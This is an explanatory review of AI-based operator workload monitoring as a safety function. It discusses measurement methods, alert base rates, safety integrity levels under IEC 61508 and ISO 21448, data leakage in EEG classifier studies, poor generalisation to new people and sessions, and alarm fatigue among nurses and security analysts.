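# Monitoring operator workload as a safety function: where AI predictions should and should not drive decisions

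## What operator workload is, how it is measured, and what a safety function must do

Operator workload monitoring means measuring or forecasting how much of a person's mental capacity a job uses while that person controls or supervises a machine. The operator may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a driver, a nurse, or a dispatcher in a power grid control room. The concept of mental workload goes back to the 1940s, according to *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, and was first used to improve the design of machines that people operate. Newer systems use an AI model to predict from brain signals, eye movements, behaviour or traffic data whether a particular operator is overloaded now or is likely to be in twenty minutes.

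Showing that a workload prediction is accurate does not settle which decisions may depend on it. A score that is wrong a third of the time can be harmless in a research file but would be unsafe if it were connected to the flight controls. In aviation, the question of what may depend on these predictions is still open, since *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) found that projects to monitor aircrew and controllers were mostly still in testing.

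### Mental workload and its neighbours

One definition of mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task is using at a given time. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) collected 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload* and concluded that none is generally accepted. Some define workload as the difference between a person's capacity and the task's demands, some as the proportion of capacity in use, and some as a ratio. NASA's definition, which *Synthetic TLX* (2026) builds on, is the cost of the mission as the operator perceives it. Perceived workload can differ from capacity in use. A veteran controller may be close to the limit and feel fine, while a trainee with half the traffic feels swamped. Two research groups can therefore disagree about workload and both be right, because they are using different definitions.

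Overload is the state in which demand exceeds capacity and performance falls. Longo and colleagues found that nearly all the definitions leave it out, because they treat demand as a share of capacity, and a share cannot exceed 100%. Underload is too little demand to keep attention on the task. Both occur in the same job, sometimes within minutes. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six dispatchers at a German energy company. They described long quiet periods of passive watching, then a network failure with everything arriving at once. The sudden change was among the things they found most exhausting. Grzeszczuk and colleagues, drawing on experience in a control tower, describe a similar pattern in air traffic control.

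According to multiple resource theory, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, people have partly separate mental resources for seeing and hearing, for words and spatial layouts, and for perceiving, thinking and responding. Two tasks interfere most when they use the same resource. A controller who is talking on the radio can still watch a screen but will struggle with a spoken warning. A single workload score doesn't show which resources are in use, which matters if a system uses the score to decide where the next message appears.

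Monitoring systems often merge other states with workload. Stress is the most confusing of these because the word has two meanings. ISO 10075-1, the international ergonomics standard on mental workload, defines mental stress as everything outside the person that affects the mind, such as the task, the equipment and the shift pattern. It calls the effect on the individual mental strain, and Rey-Becerra and colleagues point out that two people under identical stress can show different strain. In everyday English, stress means a feeling of tension or threat. Tension often rises with workload, but a person can be tense with nothing to do or calm while working at full capacity.

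Drowsiness is the transition towards sleep. Time awake, time of day and monotony all contribute to it, and a drowsy driver on an empty motorway may be unable to do even the little that the task requires. Mental fatigue is a broader reduction in the capability for mental work, and it can build up without the operator noticing. Distraction is attention to something other than the task. A driver reading a text message has enough capacity to attend to the road but is using it on the phone. Incapacitation is the inability to do the job, for instance after a stroke, a faint or a loss of oxygen. It may be sudden and total, or partial and hard to see from outside.

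These distinctions matter because different states need different responses, some of them opposites. An overloaded operator needs less work, while an underloaded one needs more. A drowsy operator needs relief, a distracted one needs a prompt, and an incapacitated one needs to be replaced, possibly within seconds. If a system detects "low engagement" but cannot distinguish underload from drowsiness, handing tasks to the automation might be sensible for a drowsy operator but would take away the little work that helps keep an underloaded one awake.

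### Four kinds of measurement

Questionnaires are the oldest and cheapest method. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, the operator rates six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. For each of the fifteen possible pairs of factors, the operator then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the final score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by fifteen. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the ratings.

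Questionnaires respond to task difficulty. Rey-Becerra and colleagues gave 96 volunteers single and combined tasks in a laboratory simulation of control-room work, and scores on all three questionnaires they tested changed with difficulty, though none of the volunteers was recruited as a professional operator. *Workload-Aware Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) lists the main weaknesses of questionnaires: the answers are subjective, remembering the experience takes mental effort, and the results do not arrive in real time. People also struggle to fill them in regularly. Grzeszczuk and colleagues cite a two-week experiment in a simulated lunar base where even the researchers taking part had trouble keeping up with short reports.

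The second method is to measure task performance, such as errors, completion times and missed calls. Performance is what safety people ultimately care about, but an operator can keep it steady for a long while by trying harder. The figures then stay flat until capacity runs out, when a warning is too late. In some jobs the figures are also hard to interpret. A shift without a collision doesn't prove that control was good, since aircraft may have come closer together than the rules allow. To detect rising workload while performance is still steady, researchers add a secondary task, such as pressing a button at each tone. Slower responses suggest that the main task is taking more capacity. This works in a laboratory, but few people would want to give an extra task to a controller who may already be overloaded.

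Physiological measures avoid the interruption because they are continuous and the operator does not have to answer anything. They include heart rate, breathing, pupil size, eye movements and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. However, they measure workload only indirectly. Pupils, for example, widen with mental effort but also in dim light. *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload in Users of a Lower Limb* (2025) notes that no objective metric counts as a gold standard, and that stress and fatigue complicate the measurement. Longo and colleagues also cite comparisons in which the body responded differently to real and simulated tasks. A model trained in a simulator may therefore be less reliable in real operation.

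The last method measures the work instead of the person, by counting things such as aircraft in a sector, alarms per minute or the length of a queue. It needs no sensors on the operator, and it is the natural basis for forecasts because flight plans are available before the flights. But it doesn't account for differences between operators or changes in the same operator. Thirty aircraft may be routine for one controller and too many for another, or for the same controller at the end of a night shift. In ISO 10075-1 terms, a count of task demand measures stress but not strain.

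Each method has different gaps, so the standard advice, repeated in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), is to combine them. The advice is sound, but Longo and colleagues found that researchers rarely use self-report, performance and physiology all together. Combining the methods also doesn't determine which one to believe when they conflict.

### From sensor to action

An operator-state classifier is a model that turns sensor or behavioural data into a label or score for workload, attention, drowsiness or incapacitation. In a classifier that uses EEG, for example, electrodes record voltages on the scalp. Software divides the recording into windows of, say, one minute and computes features from each, such as the signal strength in different frequency bands. During training, each window also has a label that the developers treat as the truth, such as a questionnaire score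 or the simulator's difficulty setting. The model learns which features go with which labels. On a working shift there are no labels, and the model computes a score from new features alone. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system issues an alert, and some rule connects the alert to an action.

Errors can enter at any link, but the label is the most suspect. No instrument measures overload directly, so the label must come from one of the four measures above and shares its gaps. If the developers used the simulator's difficulty setting, the model has learned to tell hard sessions from easy ones. An accuracy of 90% then means that the model matched the setting 90% of the time, and the setting counts as the right answer even for volunteers who found the hard session easy. Accuracy also tends to drop when the person, the task or the day changes. The threshold is a different problem because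 it is a choice. Raising it reduces false alerts but adds misses.

At the end of the chain comes the use. In rising order of authority, a system can:

1. record the score, for later study of rosters, training or equipment;
2. inform the operator, who is free to ignore it;
3. alert a supervisor, who can ask a question or send relief;
4. change the display, for example by hiding less urgent information;
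5. reassign tasks to a colleague or to automation;
6. take control of the machine.

With each use further up the list, people have less chance to catch a false prediction before it has consequences. An operator who reads "you are overloaded" can compare that with how the work is going. A supervisor has to walk over or call to check. From the fourth use onwards, the system may act before anyone has agreed, and a mistaken change to the display can hide information from an operator who was coping well. The order has exceptions. For example, an alert to a supervisor that ends up in a personnel file may harm the operator more than a rearranged screen.

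Safety engineers already think about authority in this way. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles (ISO, 2022), gives the example of a lane-keeping system that steers when it should not. If the unwanted steering disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle, that helps define how much authority the system may have. The technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, published in India by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), likewise sorts uses of AI by their final impact on the system.

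### How many alerts are true, and when acting on them pays

Suppose a classifier watches an eight-hour shift in 480 one-minute windows, and the operator is overloaded in 5% of them. That 5% is the base rate. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone, is also 90%. On average the shift comes out like this:

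| | Overload | No overload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 21.6 | 45.6 | 67.2 |
| No alert | 2.4 | 410.4 | 412.8 |
| Total | 24 | 456 | 480 |

There are about 22 true alerts, 46 false ones and 2.4 misses. The share of alerts that are true, the positive predictive value, is 21.6 divided by 67.2, or 32%. Even with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the classifier produces an alert about every seven minutes, and about two in three are false.

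The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The reason is easier to see in odds. Before any alert, the odds of overload in a given minute are 1 to 19. An alert is nine times as likely in an overloaded minute as in a normal one (90% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 9 to 19, or a 32% chance of overload. If the developers raised sensitivity to 100%, the odds after an alert would be 10 to 19, or 34%. If they instead raised specificity to 99%, the odds would be 90 to 19, or 83%. For rare states, nearly all the gain comes from avoiding false alerts. If the base rate were 1% instead of 5%, only 8% of the original classifier's alerts would be true.

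Is 32% good enough? It depends on what happens next. Let *p* be the probability that the operator really is overloaded, given the alert. Let *C* be the cost of acting when the operator is not overloaded, and *L* the loss that acting avoids when the operator is. Acting wrongly costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. Failing to act costs *L* with probability *p*. Acting is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, and rearranging gives

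*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. At *p* = 32%, acting is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 2.1 times *C*. The table gives the same result, because 21.6 gains of *L* must outweigh 45.6 losses of *C*.

A small light in the corner of the screen passes this test easily, because a false alert takes only a glance to check. Task reassignment is harder to justify, because the colleague who receives the aircraft has to build up a picture of them, and the handover adds work for the person it was supposed to relieve. When a system takes control from a competent pilot in mid-manoeuvre, *C* may be as large as *L*. The break-even probability is then 50%, well above the probability in the example.

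The test is stricter than it looks for two reasons. First, *L* counts only the loss that the action prevents, so if help arrives after the peak has passed, *L* is close to zero however bad the overload was. Second, *C* may change, because people who receive many false alerts begin to respond differently to all alerts. However, the test is easier to pass for the highest-scoring alerts, because 32% is an average over all alerts and the highest scores are usually correct more often than those just over the threshold. A designer can therefore use a low threshold for the light and a high one for the handover, but the high threshold will miss more cases, and misses matter more for the handover.

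### What a safety function must do

A standard for motor drives, quoted by Schneider Electric, defines a safety function as one meant to "achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event. Developers have to show that the function will fail rarely enough, which is a harder requirement than the break-even test of whether a system helps on average.

The general standard here is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. An overview by IEC (2022) divides every safety function into what it must do and how reliably it must do it. In the overview's example, a valve on a pressure vessel must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. Engineers derive the first requirement from a hazard analysis and the second from the risk that society tolerates. If an accident would otherwise kill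 someone about once in 10 years, a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years.

Reliability is graded in four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and the measure depends on how often the function has to act. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* explains why. An emergency shutdown that must act less than once a year (low demand) can be broken for months without harm, so the relevant measure is the probability that it fails when needed. Dangerous failures per hour are the measure for a function that must act more than once a year (high demand) or all the time, because it can't stay broken that long without harm. The bands below come from a reference poster by the instrument maker PR electronics.

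| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

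The classifier in the example misses one overloaded minute in ten. Even in low demand, SIL 1, the lowest level in the table, requires a failure rate below one in ten, so the classifier falls just short. But 24 overloaded minutes in a shift counts as high demand, where SIL 1 allows fewer than 0.00001 failures an hour. The classifier's 2.4 misses in eight hours come to 0.3 an hour, 30,000 times that limit. To meet it, the classifier would need a sensitivity of about 99.9997%.

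Most missed minutes do no harm, because the controller copes, a colleague notices or the traffic thins out. A defender of the classifier could fairly argue that only misses that would end in an accident should count as dangerous failures. By that count, the classifier meets the limit only if at most one miss in 30,000 would end in an accident. The other 29,999 are harmless because of the controller, the colleague and the traffic, not because of the classifier. If we count episodes instead of minutes, and assume that the 24 minutes form four episodes and that whatever hides the first minute of an episode also hides the rest, the classifier misses 0.4 episodes a shift, which is still 5,000 times the limit.

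The most favourable reading counts only overloads that would otherwise lead to an accident, which happen less than once a year. The classifier is then a low-demand function that removes at most nine-tenths of the risk. The reduction may be smaller because the safety function in IEC 61508 is the whole loop, including the sensor, the logic and the final element that acts. If the final element is a supervisor who responds in time to half the alerts, the loop succeeds 45% of the time. It can still be well worth having as one help among several, but no one should rely on it.

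False alerts are measured by the spurious trip rate, and they can create hazards of their own. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a railway signalling system that trips for no reason. Staff then have to direct trains by hand until they have a full overview, and during that time they are more likely to let two trains onto the same stretch of track. The workload example has 46 spurious activations a shift. Work can continue if each one only lights a lamp, but if each one reassigns tasks, the safety system itself causes the kind of disturbance it was meant to detect.

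IEC 61508's numbers are an imperfect yardstick here because the standard mainly addresses failures of a different kind from a classifier's mistakes. It distinguishes random hardware failures, where a part wears out, from systematic ones, such as a software bug or a wrong specification. A classifier can miss an overloaded minute even when the electrodes work and the code runs as written, because the features of that minute looked like those of a normal one.

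ISO 21448 addresses this kind of error. It covers hazards from systems that are free of faults but whose specification or technical capability falls short, and it lists machine learning as a relevant case. One of its examples is a camera that monitors the driver of a car with assisted steering. Harm occurs only if the steering goes wrong, the driver is not paying attention, and some condition in the scene keeps the camera from detecting the inattention. The standard calls the camera's shortcoming a functional insufficiency and the condition that exposes it a triggering condition. If the shortcoming comes from limited technical capability, such as a sensor's restricted range, it is more specifically a performance insufficiency. The standard acknowledges that such shortcomings could be called systematic faults, but it prescribes different measures for them. Developers must look for the triggering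 conditions, test in known scenarios and search for unknown ones, restrict the function where it is weak, and keep monitoring it once customers are using it. Adding a second camera protects against the failure of the first, but it helps little when both misread the same face.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so designers of control rooms or cockpits can use its reasoning but cannot claim conformity with it. IEC 61508 is being revised. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the second edition as current and expects the third in early 2027. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sorts AI software into three classes. It applies to the first class as it stands, and to the second only with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For the third, the draft extends its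 integrity levels only to the hardware that runs the software. It also notes that a person can be part of a safety-related system, but leaves the human-factors requirements largely to other documents.

Specification may be the harder obstacle. Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44% of them primarily to the specification, according to the IEC overview. The engineers of the pressure vessel could specify 2.6 bar, but nobody has an equivalent figure for overload, and a model that learns from examples does not supply one. Such models can also overemphasise common data and overlook conditions that are extreme but critical, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. In the example shift, 95% of the minutes are ordinary, and a pilot's incapacitation may not occur in the training data.

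## How well workload classifiers work on new people, tasks and days

*A Systematic Review of Ground Truth Labeling and Prediction for Cognitive Workload* covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025. In these studies, workload classifiers averaged about 85.6% accuracy on the people whose data trained them and about 80.3% on new people. They therefore made over a third more mistakes on new people, about 19.7 per hundred readings instead of 14.4.

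These averages come from studies with different tasks and methods, so the gap does not show how much accuracy any one system would lose with a new controller. Most of the 75 studies stopped at recorded data or a proposal, and only seven tested a system that responded to people's workload while they worked. Accuracy measured on recordings can carry over to a working shift only if the labels represent something close to overload and the test data differ from the training data as much as the next shift will. Published studies often fail to meet one or both conditions.

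### What the labels stand for

About 28% of the studies in the review took their labels from questionnaires that people filled in afterwards, so one rating covers a whole block of work. If a controller gives half an hour a score of 60, its quietest and busiest minutes are both labelled 60 in the training data. Feltman, Vogl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* that experts may also understate their workload, because admitting that a task was too hard can have consequences for them. They also cite an experiment in which one EEG measure took about 45 seconds to settle after a task became easier, but only 10 seconds after it became harder. Data labelled "easy" can therefore still reflect the hard task for most of a minute after the change.

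Using the task's difficulty setting as the workload label avoids the questionnaire, but the same setting can take less effort in later sessions. Hinss, Jahanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset*, recorded 29 people in three weekly sessions. The dataset, known as COG-BCI, includes MATB-II, a NASA simulation of cockpit tasks, which the volunteers did at three fixed levels of difficulty. Their effort ratings for MATB-II fell from session to session, and their tracking and reaction times improved.

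Some labels have little to do with overload. *LEAF* (2025), which presents a large general-purpose EEG model, includes a "mental workload" test that uses recordings of people before and during mental arithmetic. A model that passes can distinguish mental arithmetic from rest. But a controller on shift is rarely at rest, and it is more useful to distinguish a busy controller from an overloaded one.

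Laboratory studies also tend to vary only difficulty. Bagheri and Power (2022) warn in *Simultaneous Classification of Both Mental Workload and Stress Level* that stress and workload often change together in real life, so a classifier designed around workload alone may become unreliable outside the laboratory.

### How test data leak into training

Suppose a volunteer does an easy task for ten minutes, then a hard one for ten minutes. The developers cut the recording into 60-second windows that start every 10 seconds, which gives 55 windows per task and 110 in all. They shuffle the windows, train on 90% of them and test on the rest.

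For a test window from the middle of the hard task, the windows just before and just after it each share 50 of its 60 seconds. The chance that both are also in the test set is about 1%, so the training data almost certainly contain a near-copy of the test window with the right label. A program that copies the label of the most similar training window will score close to 100%, even if the brain signals contain no trace of workload. A recording from the next day has no near-copies in the training data, so the same program does no better than chance on it.

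Removing the overlap helps but isn't enough, because windows close together in time still share slow drifts, changes in electrode contact and the background state of the brain (*Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, 2026). In the example, the hard task always comes second, so a classifier could tell the two tasks apart just from an electrode slowly drying out. Holding out whole blocks, sessions or people addresses this problem.

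The way data are split for testing can change a classifier's measured accuracy a great deal. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with EEG-like data from 30 people, 20 windows each, where each person belongs to one of two classes. When windows are split at random, the model makes 18 errors in 600, an accuracy of 97.0%, but the same people appear in the training and test data, so recognising the person is enough to get the class. When the test holds out one person at a time, the model makes 174 errors and accuracy is 71.0%.

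*CoupleFlow* (2026) reports the same effect in real recordings, though on a different problem, identifying from EEG which voice a listener is attending to. Accuracy was inflated by 16.7 to 31.5 points when the training and test windows came from the same trials, but by at most 2 points when they came from separate trials and only the stories people listened to were the same.

In *Keeping pilots in the loop*, Yiu, Ng and colleagues had 24 cadet pilots fly hour-long cruises in an Airbus A320 simulator at three levels of automation. They cut the EEG into two-second windows and labelled each one with the automation level of its flight. They then shuffled the windows within each pilot's flight, kept 10% for testing and reached an accuracy of 99.2%. The labels do relate to workload, since the pilots rated manual flight at 59 on the NASA-TLX and fully automated flight at 24. But nearly every test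 window had neighbours in the training data from the same flight, with the same label, so a model could reach 99% by recognising the flight. The model may also have picked up a real workload signal, but the test cannot separate the two, so it gives no good reason to expect 99% accuracy on a new pilot.

The order of tasks can cause a similar problem. Shao, Li and Sun (2024), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, split their data at random and ran their simulated traffic scenes in one fixed order. They chose that order after trying several, because it made the EEG signals easiest to tell apart. Tiredness, or anything else that changes over a session, could then help the classifier.

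The most accurate indicator that Shao and his co-authors found included gamma waves, the part of the signal above 30 Hz. Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022) write in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* that artefacts from eye and muscle movement lie mostly in that band. Controllers talk more when they handle more aircraft, and talking uses jaw and face muscles. Shao and his co-authors removed artefacts with software and by visual inspection, but if any remained, the classifier could have been partly detecting speech.

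*k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy* reports that ordinary shuffled testing overstates accuracy in these designs, while holding out whole blocks tends to understate it. The true accuracy often lies between the two. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) note in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* that many papers do not describe their tests in enough detail. This makes true accuracy harder to estimate, and an average such as 85.6% may combine strict tests with ones affected by data leakage.

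### The same person on another day

In 2021 Roy and colleagues ran a competition that ruled out this kind of leak. In three laboratory sessions a week apart, fifteen volunteers did the MATB-II simulation at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level they kept a target centred and watched gauges. The medium level added fuel management, and the hard level added radio messages and a faster target. Teams received labelled EEG from the first two sessions and had to label two-second windows from the third.

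The best of ten valid entries was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, or up to about 38% with luck. Three entries did no better than chance, although they had done very well when their developers trained them on one of the first two sessions and tested them on the other. Roy and colleagues suspect that these three large neural networks had too little training data.

Results from training and testing within the same session help estimate how much of the error comes from the change of day. Hinss and colleagues did this in the same laboratory with the same simulation and averaged 69.4%, 15 points above the competition's winner. The comparison is rough because the people and methods were not identical, and information may have leaked between the training and test data within each session.

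Judging a classifier on single two-second windows is a harsh test, since a real monitor could pool a minute of them before deciding. Pooling works well against random errors but does little against drift, which pushes all thirty windows in the same direction.

Part of the drift probably comes from the person, not the equipment. In *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use*, Estepp and Christensen (2015) removed and replaced the electrodes between two sessions and found no effect on accuracy. If that holds generally, a better cap will not solve the problem, but better methods might. None of the competing teams used the unlabelled third session to adjust their models or drew on other people's data, so 54% is not an upper limit.

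### New people and foundation models

The main recent hope for classifying workload in new people is the EEG foundation model, a large neural network that learns general patterns from many recordings and is then adapted to a particular task. *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev, 2026) tested two of these models on volunteers in a virtual-reality flight simulator. Most of the volunteers were new to flying, and they completed up to 90 two-minute trials over five days. In the main comparison, the models trained mostly on one group of 11 people, and each test used a person whose recordings were not in the training data.

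The models predicted a continuous workload score and were judged by correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The best foundation model reached 0.294. In the same paper, an older approach that fed signal strength in five frequency bands into a network that handles sequences did just as well, at 0.299, yet the paper concludes that foundation models outperform earlier methods. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in the scores, which is far too little for a supervisor to tell which trainee needs help.

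The weak results may be partly due to the score the models had to predict. It combined flight logs, task difficulty, skill and learning rate, so it is a doubtful measure of cognitive load. Both foundation models improved when Shama and colleagues added data from 14 people who had worn different caps.

*OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) covers many uses of EEG besides workload and mostly tests models on unseen people. With the foundation models frozen and only a simple final layer trained for each task, five beat an established specialised network and five did worse. With full retraining for each task, seven beat it. Pretraining therefore helps, but mostly after further training on the task itself, which for workload requires labels that are hard to get.

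### New tasks, and eight Army aviators

Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023) write in *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface* that classifiers trained on one task do not generalise well to others, and they describe earlier attempts as only partly successful. Even within one study, some kinds of load are easier to detect than others. *Neural Signatures Within and Between Chess Puzzle Solving and Standard Cognitive Tasks* (2025) tested whether a classifier could use data from a consumer headband to separate two levels of difficulty. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alerts, was 63% on the n-back task, in which people compare each item with one they saw a set number of steps earlier. It did no better than chance on mental rotation and the Stroop test.

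Theta waves, which are slow brain rhythms of 4 to 8 Hz, give an idea of why. Many researchers expect them to strengthen at the front of the head as mental effort rises. In the COG-BCI recordings, frontal theta was stronger at the harder levels of MATB-II, but difficulty had no detectable effect on it in the n-back task, even though the same people did both tasks in the same sessions.

The result was the opposite in real pilots. Feltman and colleagues tested eight experienced US Army helicopter pilots in a full-motion Black Hawk simulator. On the first visit, the pilots flew four scenarios while the researchers noted what strained each of them most. On the second visit, each pilot flew a sightseeing route over San Francisco twice, first as a calm training flight and then with a talkative passenger, failing equipment, bad weather and extra demands chosen for that pilot. The extra demands were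 more chatter and radio calls for seven pilots, more tasks such as weather reports for three, and stronger turbulence for two.

| Measure | Calm flight | Hard flight | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX rating (0 to 100) | 19 | 74 | below 0.001 |
| Deviation from the set altitude | 64.7 | 70.4 | 0.51 |
| Airspeed at touchdown, in knots (target 0) | 3.6 | 19.1 | 0.05 |
| Frontal theta | 0.173 | 0.161 | 0.01 |
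| Frontal alpha | 0.159 | 0.155 | 0.04 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two flights did not really differ. Feltman and colleagues had predicted that theta would rise, but it fell in seven of the eight pilots. A classifier trained on MATB-II to associate higher theta with higher workload might therefore have indicated that these pilots' workload had fallen.

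The calm flight always came first in this study, so the EEG differences could partly reflect the passage of time. The pandemic cut the sample from a planned 16 pilots to eight, and nobody trained a classifier on the data. But the method is useful for anyone who needs better labels. All eight pilots rated the hard flight higher, by 34 to 78 points, so the label "high workload" was true for every pilot. An earlier study at the same laboratory also put Army aviators in a Black Hawk simulator, but gave everyone the same difficulties. The average rating under high workload there was only 54, and the effect on theta was close to zero.

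### Predicting the mistake instead of the state

Mental state is hard to label, so another approach is to predict the mistake directly. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. A model then predicted whether each attempt would fail from the control system's logs, without needing wearable sensors. The logs included the number of alarms, how many the operator acknowledged, which displays the operator opened and how long the response took.

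The best model was right 89.5% of the time. It caught 77.8% of the failures, and 83.8% of its failure predictions were correct. Only about 28% of attempts failed, so always predicting success would be right 72% of the time, which makes the model's accuracy less impressive than it looks beside most of the EEG results. The three scenarios also differed greatly in difficulty. By the paper's estimates, nearly everyone succeeded in the first and about two in three failed the third. A rule that predicts failure in the third scenario and success in the other two would be right about 82% of the time. The scenario was one of the model's inputs, so the behavioural data added perhaps seven percentage points of accuracy.

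A more serious problem is that the inputs cover the whole scenario. The most informative one was the number of alarms, which includes those that sounded as the plant went out of control, when the supervisor could presumably see the trouble without a model. A forecast would have to use only the first few minutes of data and still leave time to help. Amazu and colleagues did not test a prediction of this kind.

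Still, performance can be labeled with more certainty than a mental state, because a reactor either overheated or it did not. But failures are rare in real plants, so a model would have few examples to learn from outside a simulator. Rising workload also may not show in performance. The Army pilots held their altitude about equally well on both flights while their workload ratings rose by 54 points, so a model using only altitude would have had very little to detect. A supervisor also could not tell from a predicted failure whether the operator is overloaded, drowsy or badly trained, and these call for different help.

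The two approaches overlap more than they appear to. When Amazu and colleagues gave a simpler model the operators' questionnaire scores for workload and situation awareness, both scores were useful predictors, but accuracy was 84%, compared with 86% without them. The logs may already have contained much of the information in those scores. On this evidence, predicted performance is the better basis for deciding whether an operator needs help, while mental state is more useful for choosing what kind of help to give.

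### How far calibration and extra sensors go

Developers could fairly argue that a serious system would learn each operator's own patterns and combine several sensors, rather than rely on a generic classifier. Calibrating to the individual does improve accuracy. Amazu and colleagues cite a classifier that estimated control-room workload from speech and system logs. It was right 61% of the time when trained on everyone's pooled data, and about 72% on average when trained for a single operator. The five-point gap in the review of 75 studies also suggests that calibration helps.

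Classifiers can make coarse distinctions on new people without calibration. *ErgoAssist* (2026) reports 90% accuracy in telling rest from activity on unseen people, using consumer-grade EEG. Finer distinctions are harder. In *EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation* (2025), accuracy reached 90.8% with two levels of load and 78.7% with three.

There is less evidence here for combining sensors. Amazu and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed generally recommend it, but their own result with the questionnaires shows that adding a data source does not always raise accuracy.

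The competition results are harder for the developer to answer, because those models were already calibrated on two earlier days of labelled data from the same person. The best was still wrong almost half the time. Calibration would have to be repeated, possibly at the start of every shift, and would need examples of the operator under overload. No responsible manager would overload an operator in live traffic, so the examples would have to come from a simulator, where the labels would again be based on difficulty settings.

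The share of alerts that are true shows how much calibration helps. If we treat each of the review's two averages as both the sensitivity and the specificity, and assume as before that the operator is overloaded 5% of the time, about 18% of a model's alerts would be true for new people and about 24% for people already in its training data. With calibration, acting on an alert would be worthwhile if the loss it prevents is more than 3.2 times the loss from acting needlessly, instead of 4.7 times. That is a real improvement for a prompt that an operator can dismiss at a glance, but if the system hands aircraft to a colleague, about three in four handovers would still be unnecessary.

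## How nurses and security analysts respond to frequent false alarms

A prompt that takes only a glance to check is easy to justify as long as operators keep checking it, but they may not give the hundredth false alert of the week the same attention as the first. Nurses on hospital wards have dealt with mostly unhelpful alarms for years, as have analysts in security operations centres, who monitor an organisation's computers for intruders. Their responses are the best available guide to how operators would treat an additional alert about their own state.

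### Alarm volumes, and what counts as false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2.56 million alarms, including 381,560 audible ones, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* traces a higher, often-cited figure of 350 alarms per bed per day to a 12-day count at Johns Hopkins Hospital.

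An alarm can be wrong about the patient's condition, or it can be correct but require no action. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured how many alarms were valid (correct) and how many were actionable at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Actionable alarms were those that led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms for clinical conditions were valid, but only 12.9% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 38.9% were valid and 1.0% were actionable.

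Security analysts make a similar distinction. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres, who attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but the organisation had a reason to allow what it detected, such as an outdated version of Java. The 99% in the title is not a measured rate. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often gave false positives and two disagreed.

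Measured alert volumes are harder to find. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day, more than any team could read. Yang's 2024 slides on the same work list 227 reports of true attacks there over twenty years. One attack can set off many alerts, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these two numbers. The more familiar industry figures, such as 2,992 alerts a day with 63% left unaddressed, deserve less weight because they come from a security vendor (Vectra AI, *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*).

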